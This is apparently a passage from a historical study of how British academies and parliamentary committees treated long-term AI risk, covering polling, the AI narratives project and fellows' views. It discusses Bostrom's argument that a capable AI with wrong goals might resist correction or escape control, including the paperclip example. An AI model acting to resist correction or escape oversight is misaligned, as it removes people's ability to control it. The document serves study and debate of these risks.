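The committee also discussed technical work on safety, describing the DeepMind and Oxford research on interruption and citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published that June. Three of its members had visited DeepMind and talked with its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman about safety, including how a system can explore without doing damage. Six months after the committee's report, the Society published a research agenda that did not mention machines resisting interruption, although Hassabis belonged to its working group. MPs with far less expertise had found the subject within months, so it was almost certainly not too obscure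 for the Society's experts.

### The proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The committee thought it was too soon for regulations covering the whole field, but that careful scrutiny should begin at once. It recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The Commission would develop principles for AI, consult the public and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Its members would include philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

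The idea came partly from researchers who studied existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute, Price's centre at Cambridge and two allied organisations had jointly suggested a commission modelled on Warnock's. The innovation charity Nesta had proposed something similar.

The Commission would have been better placed to study long-term AI risk than the data stewardship body that the academies proposed in 2017. The Commission's subject was AI itself, including "potential developments", with no ten-year limit, and the committee said it expected the Commission to consider limits on progress. But the committee listed verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety as the issues for continued monitoring, so the Commission might well have spent its time on existing systems. Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, also played down the more distant possibilities. In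 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), she said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*.

The Royal Society did not say whether it supported the Commission. On the day the report came out, a spokesperson for the Royal Society (2016) mentioned the need for "safe and rapid use of data" and the review of data governance that the Society was carrying out with the British Academy. The Society had responded to a recommendation about AI by pointing to a project about data, although the spokesperson hoped that the review would also help the government decide how to govern AI. The academies may have been reluctant to endorse somebody else's proposal while they were preparing their own.

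The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The next day, the Royal Society (2017) issued a statement in which Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, co-chairs of the data review, welcomed the government's signal that it would draw on expertise to establish principles and regulation for AI. The risk they discussed was that of analysing huge amounts of potentially sensitive data. Donnelly added that the machine learning project was looking at the next five to ten years. None of them mentioned the proposed Commission. The British Academy (2017) issued Leyser and Richardson's comments two days after the Royal Society's statement.

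The government eventually chose the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the British Academy traced partly to the academies' proposals. The academies' approach, which began with data, evidently had more influence than the existential risk centres' suggestion.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In the summer of 2017, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence began its own inquiry into the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Its *Call for evidence* (2017) set out this remit and invited anyone to submit up to six pages by 6 September. The questions covered the pace of technological change, ethics and the role of government, and the committee received 207 pieces of evidence, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee publishes written evidence*. The question about pace gave respondents an obvious opportunity to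 discuss AGI.

No one gave oral evidence on behalf of either academy, judging by the witness list in the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Some fellows appeared as individual experts, including the computer scientist Wendy Hall FRS and the statistician David Spiegelhalter FRS. Either academy could still have sent written evidence.

Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the warning, was a witness at the Lords committee's first session, with Hall and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford. In the Commons, a representative of the Royal Society had answered the opening question about general AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute had spoken second. The Lords committee's invitation to Bostrom shows that it wanted to hear from him early, but not how far its members agreed with him.

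The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. Its section on recent reports covers the Royal Society's study of machine learning and the two academies' joint report on data governance. Neither publication gives the academies' view of Bostrom's argument.

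## Public opinion research and the study of AI stories

Early in its machine learning project, the Royal Society commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what the public knew about the technology and what worried them. The findings affected both the Society's publicity and the research agenda in its 2017 report, which it chose partly to address public concerns. A worry the pollsters missed was therefore less likely to appear on that agenda.

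### The Ipsos MORI study

Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) covers a survey, a set of discussions and an online forum. In January and February 2016, interviewers surveyed 978 people aged 15 or over in their homes across Great Britain. In March, 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham spent a Friday evening and all of Saturday discussing machine learning. Ten people in Oxford who were comfortable with technology met for one evening, as did eight in Huddersfield who relied heavily on public services. Later, 244 people joined the online forum. Only the survey can show how common an opinion was, while the discussions were meant to explain why people held their opinions.

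In the survey, 9% of respondents had heard the term "machine learning" (14% of men and 4% of women), but 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses that the interviewers described. Awareness of each use ranged from 76% for computers that recognise speech to 30% for computers that invest in the stock market. When asked about machine learning in general, 29% thought the benefits were bigger than the risks, 29% thought the risks were bigger and 36% thought they were equal.

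Opinions differed much more from one use to another. Face recognition to catch criminals was the most popular use, with 61% seeing more benefit than risk and 15% seeing more risk than benefit. For military robots that make their own decisions, the figures were 22% and 48%.

Ipsos MORI also asked people to imagine that an investment company was using a computer to invest their retirement savings. Of the half who were told that the computer would invest the money automatically, 24% were comfortable with this and 44% were "not at all comfortable". Of the half who were told that a human adviser would decide whether to authorise each investment, 34% were comfortable and 25% were "not at all comfortable". People evidently valued having a person in charge, though most were still uneasy.

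The discussions covered health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. Participants were most enthusiastic about medical diagnosis. They heard about software that measured 6,642 features of breast cancer tissue, compared with the three that doctors had looked at, but they insisted that a doctor should review the diagnosis and deliver the news. They thought driverless cars posed the greatest risk to society. The Birmingham group compared a future in which human drivers caused 1,000 deaths a year with one in which malfunctioning driverless cars caused 500, and many still wanted an assurance that the driverless cars would cause no accidents. Participants liked the idea of predicting where crimes would happen, but feared that it would give the police an excuse to target particular groups. Hardly any of them saw the point of machine-written poetry.

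Ipsos MORI sorted participants' worries into four types:

- **Harm:** a driverless car might crash, or a machine might misdiagnose a patient.
- **Replacement:** people might lose their jobs, or lose skills such as reading a map.
- **Impersonal services:** a visit to the doctor might become a visit to a room with a computer in it.
- **Restricted choice:** a program might label someone as depressed, say, and the label might affect their career and driving licence.

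### Whether the study could have found fear of superintelligence

None of the remarks that Ipsos MORI quoted from participants mentions superintelligence or robots taking over the world. This probably partly reflects what people really thought. Many participants doubted that a machine could learn to make decisions at all, so they had little reason to fear one cleverer than people. One in Birmingham objected that the explanation made the computer sound intelligent, "like us, and it can't be".

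The study's design also made the fear unlikely to come up. Participants spent most of their time on existing or near-term uses that the organisers had chosen. In the survey question about risk, respondents read that some people saw dangers because "the learning process of a computer is not always perfect". Bostrom argues almost the reverse, that a machine becomes more dangerous as it gets better at achieving the wrong goal. No answer to the question could have expressed that worry.

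Survey respondents considered military robots riskier than any other use. The public discussions a few weeks later did not include military robots as a subject, although they are the most obvious case of people handing dangerous decisions to machines. Ipsos MORI explained that the public engagement did not cover robotics and drones in detail, in line with the scope of the Society's project.

A few participants raised related worries anyway. A Londoner thought that governments and businesses would prefer "an obedient robot" to a disobedient human, and that machines would soon take away anyone who spoke out against the system. Ipsos MORI classified this as a concern about replacement. The Londoner also feared machines with power over people, but these machines would do exactly what their owners wanted. Solving the control problem would not address this fear, and could make matters worse by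 giving a bad government more reliable robots.

A participant in Birmingham came closer to Bostrom's concern by asking whether a machine that had been taught ethics, and then kept teaching itself, might "transform the ethics into something you didn't expect". About two months later, Jim Dowd asked the Royal Society's witness in Parliament much the same question. Ipsos MORI quoted the Birmingham remark to illustrate a concern that people might not understand a machine's algorithms, and therefore its ethics, but this concern did not become one of the four main types of worry.

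Ipsos MORI also noted that some participants had a more general concern about "relinquishing control to machines", but did not explain what these participants thought would happen next. Members of the online forum wanted people to be able to override a machine and take control at any time. Ensuring that people can correct machines is half of the control problem, although the examples the members had been given were of technologies such as driverless cars and robot carers.

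In the study, fear of superintelligence was not prominent when people talked about everyday uses of machine learning. The study does not show how many people had that fear, because nobody asked them about it.

The Society took the results to machine learning researchers at a conference in 2016. The abstract for the session, *People and machines*, lists the public's key questions as why people use the technology, for what purpose, and who gains or loses. In November 2017, Claire Craig added in slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology that questions such as who is in control have "context-specific answers". That is sensible for a cancer scanner or a loan program, but it does not fit AGI, and neither does the Society's case for regulating each sector separately.

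### The AI narratives project

The Society also wanted to know where people's ideas about AI came from. It set up the AI narratives project with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. Both organisations believed that stories about a technology, true or invented, could affect how it developed. The Centre's *AI Narratives* gives regulation and public opinion as examples of what such stories can influence.

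More than 150 people attended four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018. Literary scholars and historians discussed the most common stories about intelligent machines and where those stories came from. Scientists who had experienced public arguments about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described what they had learned. A workshop called "AI myth and reality" included AI researchers, and journalists and artists came to the last workshop to discuss how to talk about AI.

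The Royal Society published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* on 11 December 2018, the day of the final "You and AI" event. Four Cambridge academics and three Society staff made up the project team, and the peer reviewers included Zoubin Ghahramani, from the machine learning working group, and Angela McLean, who oversaw the lectures. The publication presents the conclusions of the workshops and does not mention approval by Council, so it has less authority than the 2017 report but more than a record of what individual speakers said.

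Homer's god of metalworking has intelligent golden servants, and Talos, a bronze giant who throws stones at pirates, has been called "the first killer robot". Medieval scholars supposedly built a bronze head that could answer any question. The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by Karel Čapek in which the robots destroy their makers.

The team also explained why so many of these stories end badly. Fiction needs conflict, so a perfect world makes a dull plot. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, and newspapers in a hurry use a familiar picture. In Britain, that picture is often the Terminator, even for articles about AI safety.

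At the first workshop, a researcher who had analysed subtitles from a collection of more than 100,000 reported that control, or its loss, was a recurring theme in films about AI. The team wrote that this "directly reflected" the findings of the Society's public dialogue. Ipsos MORI's own account of the dialogue gives control less prominence than this suggests, and does not include it among participants' four main worries.

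### The argument about extreme hopes and fears

The project team argued that most people know little about the science of AI, so they rely on their experience of existing products and on stories about the future. But those stories focus on a small part of current research or on things that are "decades if not centuries away".

Stories that promise too much can lead investors and the public to expect results that researchers cannot deliver. If those results don't arrive, people lose confidence in the whole field. The team gave the example of an American official's 1954 promise that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", which critics were still quoting decades later. Hype can also draw research money away from other fields.

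According to the team, frightening stories may also distract people from existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, or discourage them from adopting useful technology. Politicians may respond to the stories with rules that hold back innovation, or spend time regulating something that does not need it.

Much of this is reasonable. A debate about work that is limited to humanoid robots will miss most of the ways software changes jobs, and a newspaper that illustrates a story about medical software with a metal skeleton is misleading its readers. The team criticised optimistic stories as well as frightening ones, which suggests that promoting AI was not its only aim.

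The team wrote that trying to control public narratives was "neither achievable nor desirable". It recommended milder remedies: more varied storytellers, better ways of explaining uncertainty and more public discussion. It also suggested stories about everyday uses of AI and about intelligence without a human body, such as an ant colony's.

### A claim to assess or a story to manage

Someone who wants to reduce "false fears" has to know which fears are false. These short passages show how the project team treated the more extreme ones:

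| Subject | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Debate | "false fears may misdirect public debate" |
| Regulation | "over-regulation that suffocates growth and innovation" |
| Timing | "may take decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all" |
| Possible benefit | "Narratives of extreme fear can have potentially beneficial outcomes" |

The passage on timing puts human-like AI further off than the Society's earlier "still some time" did, again without a source. The passage on regulation assumes, also without argument, that what people fear will not need much regulation.

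The team listed AI that enslaves or destroys people among the extreme fears, and paired it with the hope that AI will provide powerful new defences. It did not ask whether a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goal or resist correction. It mentioned value alignment, which Chris Green had asked about in Parliament, only in a list of themes that fiction has explored.

The team suggested that fear of domination by AI might reflect a history in which some groups justified ruling others by claiming to be more intelligent. This explanation made it seem irrelevant whether the fear was well founded. It may well be partly right, but the same history could equally be a reason to take the fear seriously, since many people suffered badly when others had much more power than they did.

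The team quoted a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, including their hope that AI might help to eradicate war, disease and poverty, and their claim that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history. The team left out the next sentence, which warns that it might also be the last, unless people learn how to avoid the risks. The team had therefore read one of the best-known statements of the danger by serious scientists, but used it only as an example of optimism. MPs had quoted another warning from the same scientists two years earlier.

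Russell and Huw Price, who both took long-term AI risk seriously, spoke at the workshop on myth and reality. The organisers were therefore aware of the concern and willing to hear from people who held it, but the published findings included no assessment of the risk.

The team also identified possible benefits of fear. In the discussion of nuclear power, some participants thought that fear had helped to build a concern for safety into the industry. The team concluded that fear might encourage people to consider safety early in the development of other technologies. It also recommended that experts agree on a range of credible scenarios for public discussion. If the team had drawn up such scenarios for AI, it would have had to decide whether to include loss of control.

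Mostly, though, the team treated the more extreme fears as stories to manage. Its mandate partly explains this, since a study of narratives can describe the effects of frightening stories without deciding whether they are true. But the team called some of them false and warned against regulating in response, so it needed to give reasons.

The Society's publicity made the practical aim clearer. Its news release *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) called for more varied portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence" in its potential, and contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat popular in Japan. *AI narratives*, the Society's archived page about the project, traces the common idea of AI as an embodied, superhuman intelligence to centuries of storytelling. In an article on Robohub, the Society contrasted the dominant stories with "the reality of AI", such as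 systems that detect breast cancer or help emergency services respond to floods. These are good examples of AI in 2018, but they are not evidence about what researchers might build later.

### Fears that appear in fiction

A fear that appears in fiction can still be well founded. The source of an idea may explain why people find it vivid, but whether it is true depends on the evidence. For example, the Greek myth of Talos, a bronze automaton that guarded Crete, is no reason to dismiss concerns about autonomous weapons, on which MPs heard evidence in 2016.

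A feared outcome does not become more likely because many films depict it. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has a poor reason for the fear, even if there are better ones.

The project team grouped implausible AI with humanoid robots as distractions from present problems. Films usually show an angry machine with a body, but Bostrom's argument requires neither. By pointing this out when it complained about humanoid robots, the team could have corrected the popular picture of the danger and explained the serious argument.

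There was also little direct evidence that films were responsible for public anxiety. In Ipsos MORI's survey, 75% of those who knew about at least one use of machine learning had heard of it through mainstream media, and 21% through entertainment. (The question was about existing technologies, though, and fiction may have more influence on what people expect of the future.)

### A survey that asked about more powerful computers

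Two members of the project team, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC on a survey that asked the public about some of these stories. Their paper, *Scary Robots* (2019), reports answers from 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the British population. The 85% who said they had heard of AI were asked about eight things it might do. They rated their excitement or concern about each one, and how likely it was, on scales from 1 to 10. The table counts only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

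| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
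| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

Nearly half of respondents were concerned that computers might become more powerful than people, and almost twice as many thought this likely as thought it unlikely. In each age group, between 20% and 23% expected it to affect them in their lifetime. This fear was more common than one would have guessed from the Ipsos MORI discussions.

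The two studies asked different questions, so they do not show that fear increased between 2016 and 2019. Presenting people with a frightening idea may also create some of the concern that a survey measures. When Cave and colleagues asked people to explain AI to a friend, 7.7% expressed anxiety without being prompted. One person wrote that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over".

The question has its own weakness as a measure of concern about long-term risk. The researchers called this possibility "Uprising", but the statement mentions only computers becoming more powerful than people, not harming anybody or escaping human control. Some respondents may have been thinking of faster calculation or of companies that own powerful computers. The result is better evidence of unease about machines overtaking people than of belief in Bostrom's argument.

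The survey also gives some reason to doubt that people simply get their ideas about AI from frightening newspaper stories. People in higher social grades were more likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (47%, against 39% in lower grades). Cave and colleagues found this surprising, given how often tabloids print pictures of the Terminator. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, only 14 mentioned fiction. The researchers thought this was too few to support conclusions and recommended further work on where people got their ideas.

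Cave and colleagues were more cautious about the word "extreme" than the 2018 project team. They acknowledged that whether an idea about AI counts as extreme depends on one's standpoint, because experts disagree widely about what AI could do, and they cited Müller and Bostrom's survey. They still considered four of the eight possibilities extreme, and wrote that 10% to 20% of the population was a large number to hold such views. The four apparently did not include computers becoming more powerful than people, since 30% of respondents thought that likely.

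## What fellows and presidents said in their own names

The warnings about AI that reached MPs and newspapers carried some of the most famous names in British science, so it is easy to assume that the academies were ignoring a large body of opinion among their own fellows. In fact only a few fellows raised the alarm. The two people who argued the case in most detail, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, belonged to neither academy between 2015 and 2021. (Russell is a British computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI.)

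| Person | Academy and year of election | Position before 2021 | Where they stated it | Academy name or platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees | FRS 1979, president 2005–2010 | New technologies, including AI, could end civilisation | Books and talks | None for this claim |
| Stephen Hawking | FRS 1974 | AI could end the human race | Interview and newspaper article | None for this claim |
| Huw Price | FBA 2012 | Machine intelligence could have bad and irreversible effects | Cambridge events | Spoke at a Royal Society workshop on AI stories |
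| Elon Musk | FRS 2018 | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | Public interview | None for this claim |
| Demis Hassabis | FRS 2018 | Safety needs serious thought, but human-level AI is not close | Online essay | Royal Society talks on other aspects of AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | FRS 1998 | Human-level AI is decades away, and people may not be able to control it | Conversation | At a Royal Society conference, but off the stage |
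| Venki Ramakrishnan | FRS 2003, president 2015–2020 | Nobody can foresee where AI will lead | Essay and online remarks | Signed the remarks as president |
| Margaret Boden | FBA 1983 | Machines will not take over | Book and interview | British Academy magazine |
| Neil Lawrence | Neither | Bostrom's argument is mistaken and a distraction | Personal website | None for this claim |
| Nick Bostrom | Neither | Superintelligence is an existential risk | *Superintelligence* (2014) | Royal Society panel in 2015 |
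| Stuart Russell | Neither | Machines with the wrong goals could be disastrous | Articles and open letters | Spoke at the same workshop as Price |

The Royal Society elected both Hassabis and Musk as fellows in May 2018, less than two weeks after Hassabis gave the opening "You and AI" lecture. When the Royal Society (2015) announced its working group on machine learning, it listed Hassabis as FRSA, which is easy to misread but means a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts, a different body.

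For most of the period, the fellows publicly raising the alarm were the astronomer Rees, the physicist Hawking (who died in March 2018) and the philosopher Price. None of them built AI systems, so an academy would not automatically have asked them about machine learning. That doesn't make them wrong, since much of Bostrom's argument is about goals and reasons rather than engineering.

### Rees, Hawking and Price

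Rees had been worrying about such dangers the longest. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. AI was only one of the threats he discussed, and he was at least as concerned about engineered diseases and the harm that a few malicious people could do with them. In later talks and articles, he usually noted that some specialists wanted early safeguards on AI, while others, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, considered this premature.

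Hawking warned more bluntly that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a line quoted in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* by MIRI, a Californian institute that studies how to control advanced AI. He reasoned that people evolve slowly and could not keep up with machines that redesigned themselves. This argument about speed doesn't explain why the machines would do any harm. To explain that, Bostrom needed two more premises, one about machines having the wrong goals and another about their resisting correction.

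Price was more interested in whether people could undo the change. He spoke of a tipping point at which "intelligence escapes its biological constraints". *Machine Superintelligence and Humanity*, a report by Jesus College, Cambridge, on its conference about superintelligence, quotes him and adds that the consequences may be unfavourable and irreversible. The conference delegates included Hassabis and Hermann Hauser, both members of the Royal Society's working group.

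Rees and Price had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Hawking was an adviser to it. According to CRASSH, a Cambridge centre for research in the humanities and social sciences, CSER and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, organised a private conference on AI that led to an open letter in January 2015. All three men signed the letter, giving their university posts and in some cases their prizes, but none mentioned an academy.

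Hawking and Price also spoke publicly about AI risks other than superintelligence. In July 2015, they joined more than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers in asking the United Nations to ban weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control, according to CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015).

The fellows who were worried about long-term AI risk did most of their public work on it through a university centre and a charity. They may also have pressed the academies in private, but published documents would not show this.

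### What Hassabis asked for

Hassabis's position is harder to classify. In January 2015 the website Edge published nearly 200 short essays on machines that think, including *General Purpose Learning Machines* by the three founders of DeepMind (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They wrote that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI, and that they had been arguing this for years. But they rejected the idea that human-level AI was imminent. They thought Hollywood had contributed to the doomsday images in the media, and that "the reality is not so extreme".

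The DeepMind founders expected the remaining technical problems to take a generation of talented researchers. If a generation is about 25 years, that means around 2040, which was also the median estimate in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The founders and Bostrom therefore differed much less in their dates than in their tone.

The founders also said in the essay that researchers could use those years to work on "subtle safety and ethical questions". Two years later, the Royal Society told readers that AGI was some time away but did not mention the work to be done in the meantime, although Hassabis was in the working group and could have contributed that point.

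The essay's weakness is that it doesn't describe any of those questions. It also came from the founders of a company that was trying to build AGI. They had good reason to appear responsible and to calm people down, and the essay does both.

### Who signed the open letter of January 2015

The open letter is a rough guide to how the working group's members felt about safety research shortly before the Society recruited them. The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), shares its title with the accompanying paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. It describes recent progress in AI, mentions the hope of eradicating disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

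CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (11 January 2015) reported more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. The total eventually passed 11,000.

At least two of the working group's 14 members signed, Hassabis and Boden. Both are among the more than 80 people whom the institute named as prominent signatories, and some of the other 12 members may be among the thousands of less prominent ones. The Society had originally announced a fifteenth member, Mirella Lapata, a professor of informatics at Edinburgh, who is not on the prominent list. The smaller Core Group that set the project's scope had eight members, according to the Royal Society, and at least two of them signed, Hassabis and the Oxford machine learning researcher Michael Osborne.

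At least five of the prominent signatories were already fellows of one of the academies: Rees, Hawking and Hinton of the Royal Society, and Price and Boden of the British Academy. The two academies together had well over 2,000 fellows, so the list is not evidence that fellows in general were worried. Most fellows, however, worked in fields where nobody would have thought of asking them to sign.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer believed in extinction risk. The letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or AGI, and its closest reference to a danger is the phrase "potential pitfalls". Somebody who cared only about safer driverless cars could have signed it, as could somebody who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% but thought that was enough to justify some research. The accompanying paper did discuss superintelligent systems, along with existing ones.

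The list of signatories shows how broad the agreement was. It includes Bostrom, but also Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI will wipe people out. Newspapers and websites described the letter less carefully. Gizmodo's headline was *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, although the story explained that the signatories did not want to ban AI research.

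Later texts asked signers to commit themselves to more:

| Text | What it asks signers to endorse |
|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Planning for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact |
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |

Even the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) leave room for doubt, because someone who expects AI risks to have a tiny impact need only support a tiny effort to address them. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* leaves much less room by ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Hinton both signed it in 2023, but their 2015 signatures don't show that they already held that position.

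### Boden's doubts

Boden is the clearest example of someone who supported safety research without expecting a takeover. She signed the letter and advised CSER, but told the British Academy's magazine in 2018 that machines would not take over the planet.

In *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016), Margaret Boden treated human-level AI as possible in principle but very unlikely in practice, because nobody had found a way to give machines people's common sense and grasp of relevance. She worried more about uses of AI that were already close, such as machines that keep old people company. She had helped to write the research councils' five principles of robotics, which Philip Nelson mentioned to MPs in 2016. The principles treat robots as tools and place responsibility on the people who design and use them.

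Boden's support for research on controlling human-level AI was consistent with her belief that such AI is possible but improbable, since the possibility is reason enough to want some research. Her idea of AI as a tool is weaker, because Bostrom's argument is about a machine that its owner can't stop using at will, as they could a tool. She raised a milder form of the same worry herself when she spoke about unwelcome solutions in the interview.

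### Lawrence's objections to *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that many senior intellectuals did not know the recent work on superintelligence and that people kept bringing up science fiction instead. This complaint fits some of the academies' publicity but not Neil Lawrence. While serving on the working group in 2016, Lawrence published a long review of Bostrom's book, and he later gave a seminar about it at Bostrom's institute. At least one member of the group had therefore studied the argument closely and rejected it before the Society's report came out.

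Lawrence pointed out that machines had already far surpassed people at weather forecasting, but he objected to the idea of one mind that is better than people at everything and pursues a single fixed goal.

Part of his case rests on a ratio that he called the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = rate of computation / rate of communication

A computer that performs 10 billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second has a factor of about 10 operations per bit. A human brain might perform 10^15 operations a second, but a person can communicate only around 100 bits a second, so the factor is about 10^13. Lawrence believed that human intelligence developed around this limit on communication, as people learned to guess what others were thinking. If human emotional intelligence comes from that limit, a machine without the limit may never match it, and improving a machine in one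 respect could make it worse in another.

This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will ever beat people at everything. Bostrom defined superintelligence in nearly those terms, so the objection somewhat weakens his definition. It does much less to weaken the case that such machines are dangerous, because a machine could be hopeless at sympathy and still be very hard to stop if it were far better than people at science, planning and breaking into computers.

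Lawrence also argued that uncertainty limits what any intelligence can do. Small errors grow as a forecast extends further ahead, and beyond some point extra computing power hardly helps. He is surely right, but people face the same limit. A chess program can't calculate to the end of most games, but it still wins because it calculates further ahead than its opponent.

Lawrence then criticised one of Bostrom's stranger examples, in which a machine has the goal of making a million paperclips and has made them. Because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, it goes on using up resources to reduce the tiny chance of a mistake. Lawrence thought this was the opposite of intelligent behaviour, since a sensible system waits and avoids wasting energy when it is uncertain.

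Whether waiting is sensible, however, depends on what the system counts as a loss. Lawrence noted that the right moment to act depends on what would be lost by acting and what would be lost by being wrong. His definition of intelligence includes saving energy, so a wasteful machine would not qualify as intelligent. A machine whose goal mentions only paperclips has no such reason to save energy. Its makers would have to remember to include that loss in the goal, and Bostrom's original worry was that they might leave out something important.

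Much the same applies to Lawrence's claim that a system with a simplistic final goal could not be a superintelligence, because even the simplest person balances several conflicting goals. The paperclip machine would be no less dangerous under another name. His stronger point was about engineering. Researchers in 2016 gave learning systems narrow objectives tied to particular tasks, and he saw little resemblance between these and the lasting final goals in Bostrom's book. This bears on how likely such a machine is, so Bostrom's supporters can't answer it just by showing that one is conceivable.

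Lawrence's last main objection was that people could not usefully prepare rules for a technology whose form they couldn't predict. His example was Jules Verne, who correctly predicted in 1865 that people would travel to the Moon, but had them go there in a shell fired from an enormous gun. The example supports him only in part, because although nobody in 1865 could have designed a heat shield for a spacecraft, it was already clear that the passengers would need air.

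Other readers judged the book more kindly, including Brundage (2015) in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review in the journal *Futures*. Lawrence's own fears were about the present. Companies were collecting so much personal data that fairly simple programs could predict what people would do, and he worried that talk of Armageddon would distract from this. He considered rules on data the most obvious way to influence the development of AI, and complained that Bostrom had ignored them. The two academies also concentrated on data. Lawrence's review is the fullest defence of that priority by anyone in the working group, though it doesn't show that the academies got the idea from him.

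The Royal Society's report contains neither Lawrence's objections nor the answers to them.

### Ramakrishnan's remarks as president

Venki Ramakrishnan, a biologist who shared the 2009 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, became president of the Royal Society days after it launched the machine learning project. He contributed to *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of 25 essays on AI whose other authors included Russell and Tallinn. In his essay, "Will Computers Become Our Overlords?", he suggests that people fear AI because they believe intelligence is what makes them special. Like the Society's study of AI stories, this may explain the fear but doesn't show whether it is justified.

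He was more open about the future in remarks accompanying Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, which was linked to the book. He wrote that the field was changing so fast that "we cannot foresee what new technical breakthroughs lie ahead" or how AI would transform society. He wanted specialists and broader thinkers to assess the state of AI regularly, including what society should avoid.

This is hard to reconcile with the Society's statement, published under its own name, that AGI is "still some time" away. If nobody can foresee the breakthroughs, nobody can be very sure of that. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar point on the same page, recalling that his teacher was asked in the 1950s whether computers would ever understand language. The teacher answered "Never", then explained that this meant at least 50 years.

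Ramakrishnan did not say what society should avoid, and he could just as easily have meant unemployment or surveillance as superintelligence. He signed as president of the Royal Society, which gave the remarks more weight than an ordinary fellow's opinion, but they appeared on an outside website and Council had not adopted them as policy. He almost certainly knew of the warning, since Edge lists him with Rees, Bostrom, Russell and Hassabis as having taken part in the meetings, dinners and events that led up to the conference.

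Ramakrishnan's speeches to the Society suggest that he had more pressing concerns. In *Anniversary Address from Sir Venki Ramakrishnan, President of the Royal Society* (Ramakrishnan, 2017), he named the year's key issues as relations with the European Union and other countries, science funding, and how best to use that funding. In *Anniversary Day Address 2020* (Ramakrishnan, 2020), he looked back on his five years in office and recalled wanting to give science a more central place in national life and to broaden education. Brexit threatened the Society's members directly and immediately, so it is not surprising that he put it ahead of AGI.

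### Hinton before and after 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is now the Royal Society fellow people most associate with long-term AI risk, but he was not campaigning about it at the time, so he was not among those the academies ignored. His keynote at the Society's 2015 conference was about how far neural networks might go, and he continued to work part-time at Google until 2023.

But Hinton was not reassuring in conversation. Raffi Khatchadourian of *The New Yorker* found him talking to Bostrom as that conference was ending, and reported the exchange in "The Doomsday Invention" (2015). Hinton said he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and he knew of few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

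Hinton therefore already accepted much of the argument in 2015, but he was less worried than he later became because he thought there was plenty of time. His views lend little support to the idea that long-term risk was a fantasy, or to the idea that leading AI researchers were urging the academies to act.

In 2023, Hinton mainly changed his mind about when machines would overtake people. After seeing what large language models could do, he said he had expected it to take 30 to 50 years or more but no longer did. He left Google that May to speak freely, and *Are We Doomed* describes him as having since become a public authority on AI threats. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he had also failed to anticipate how quickly neural networks, his own speciality, would improve in the early 2010s.

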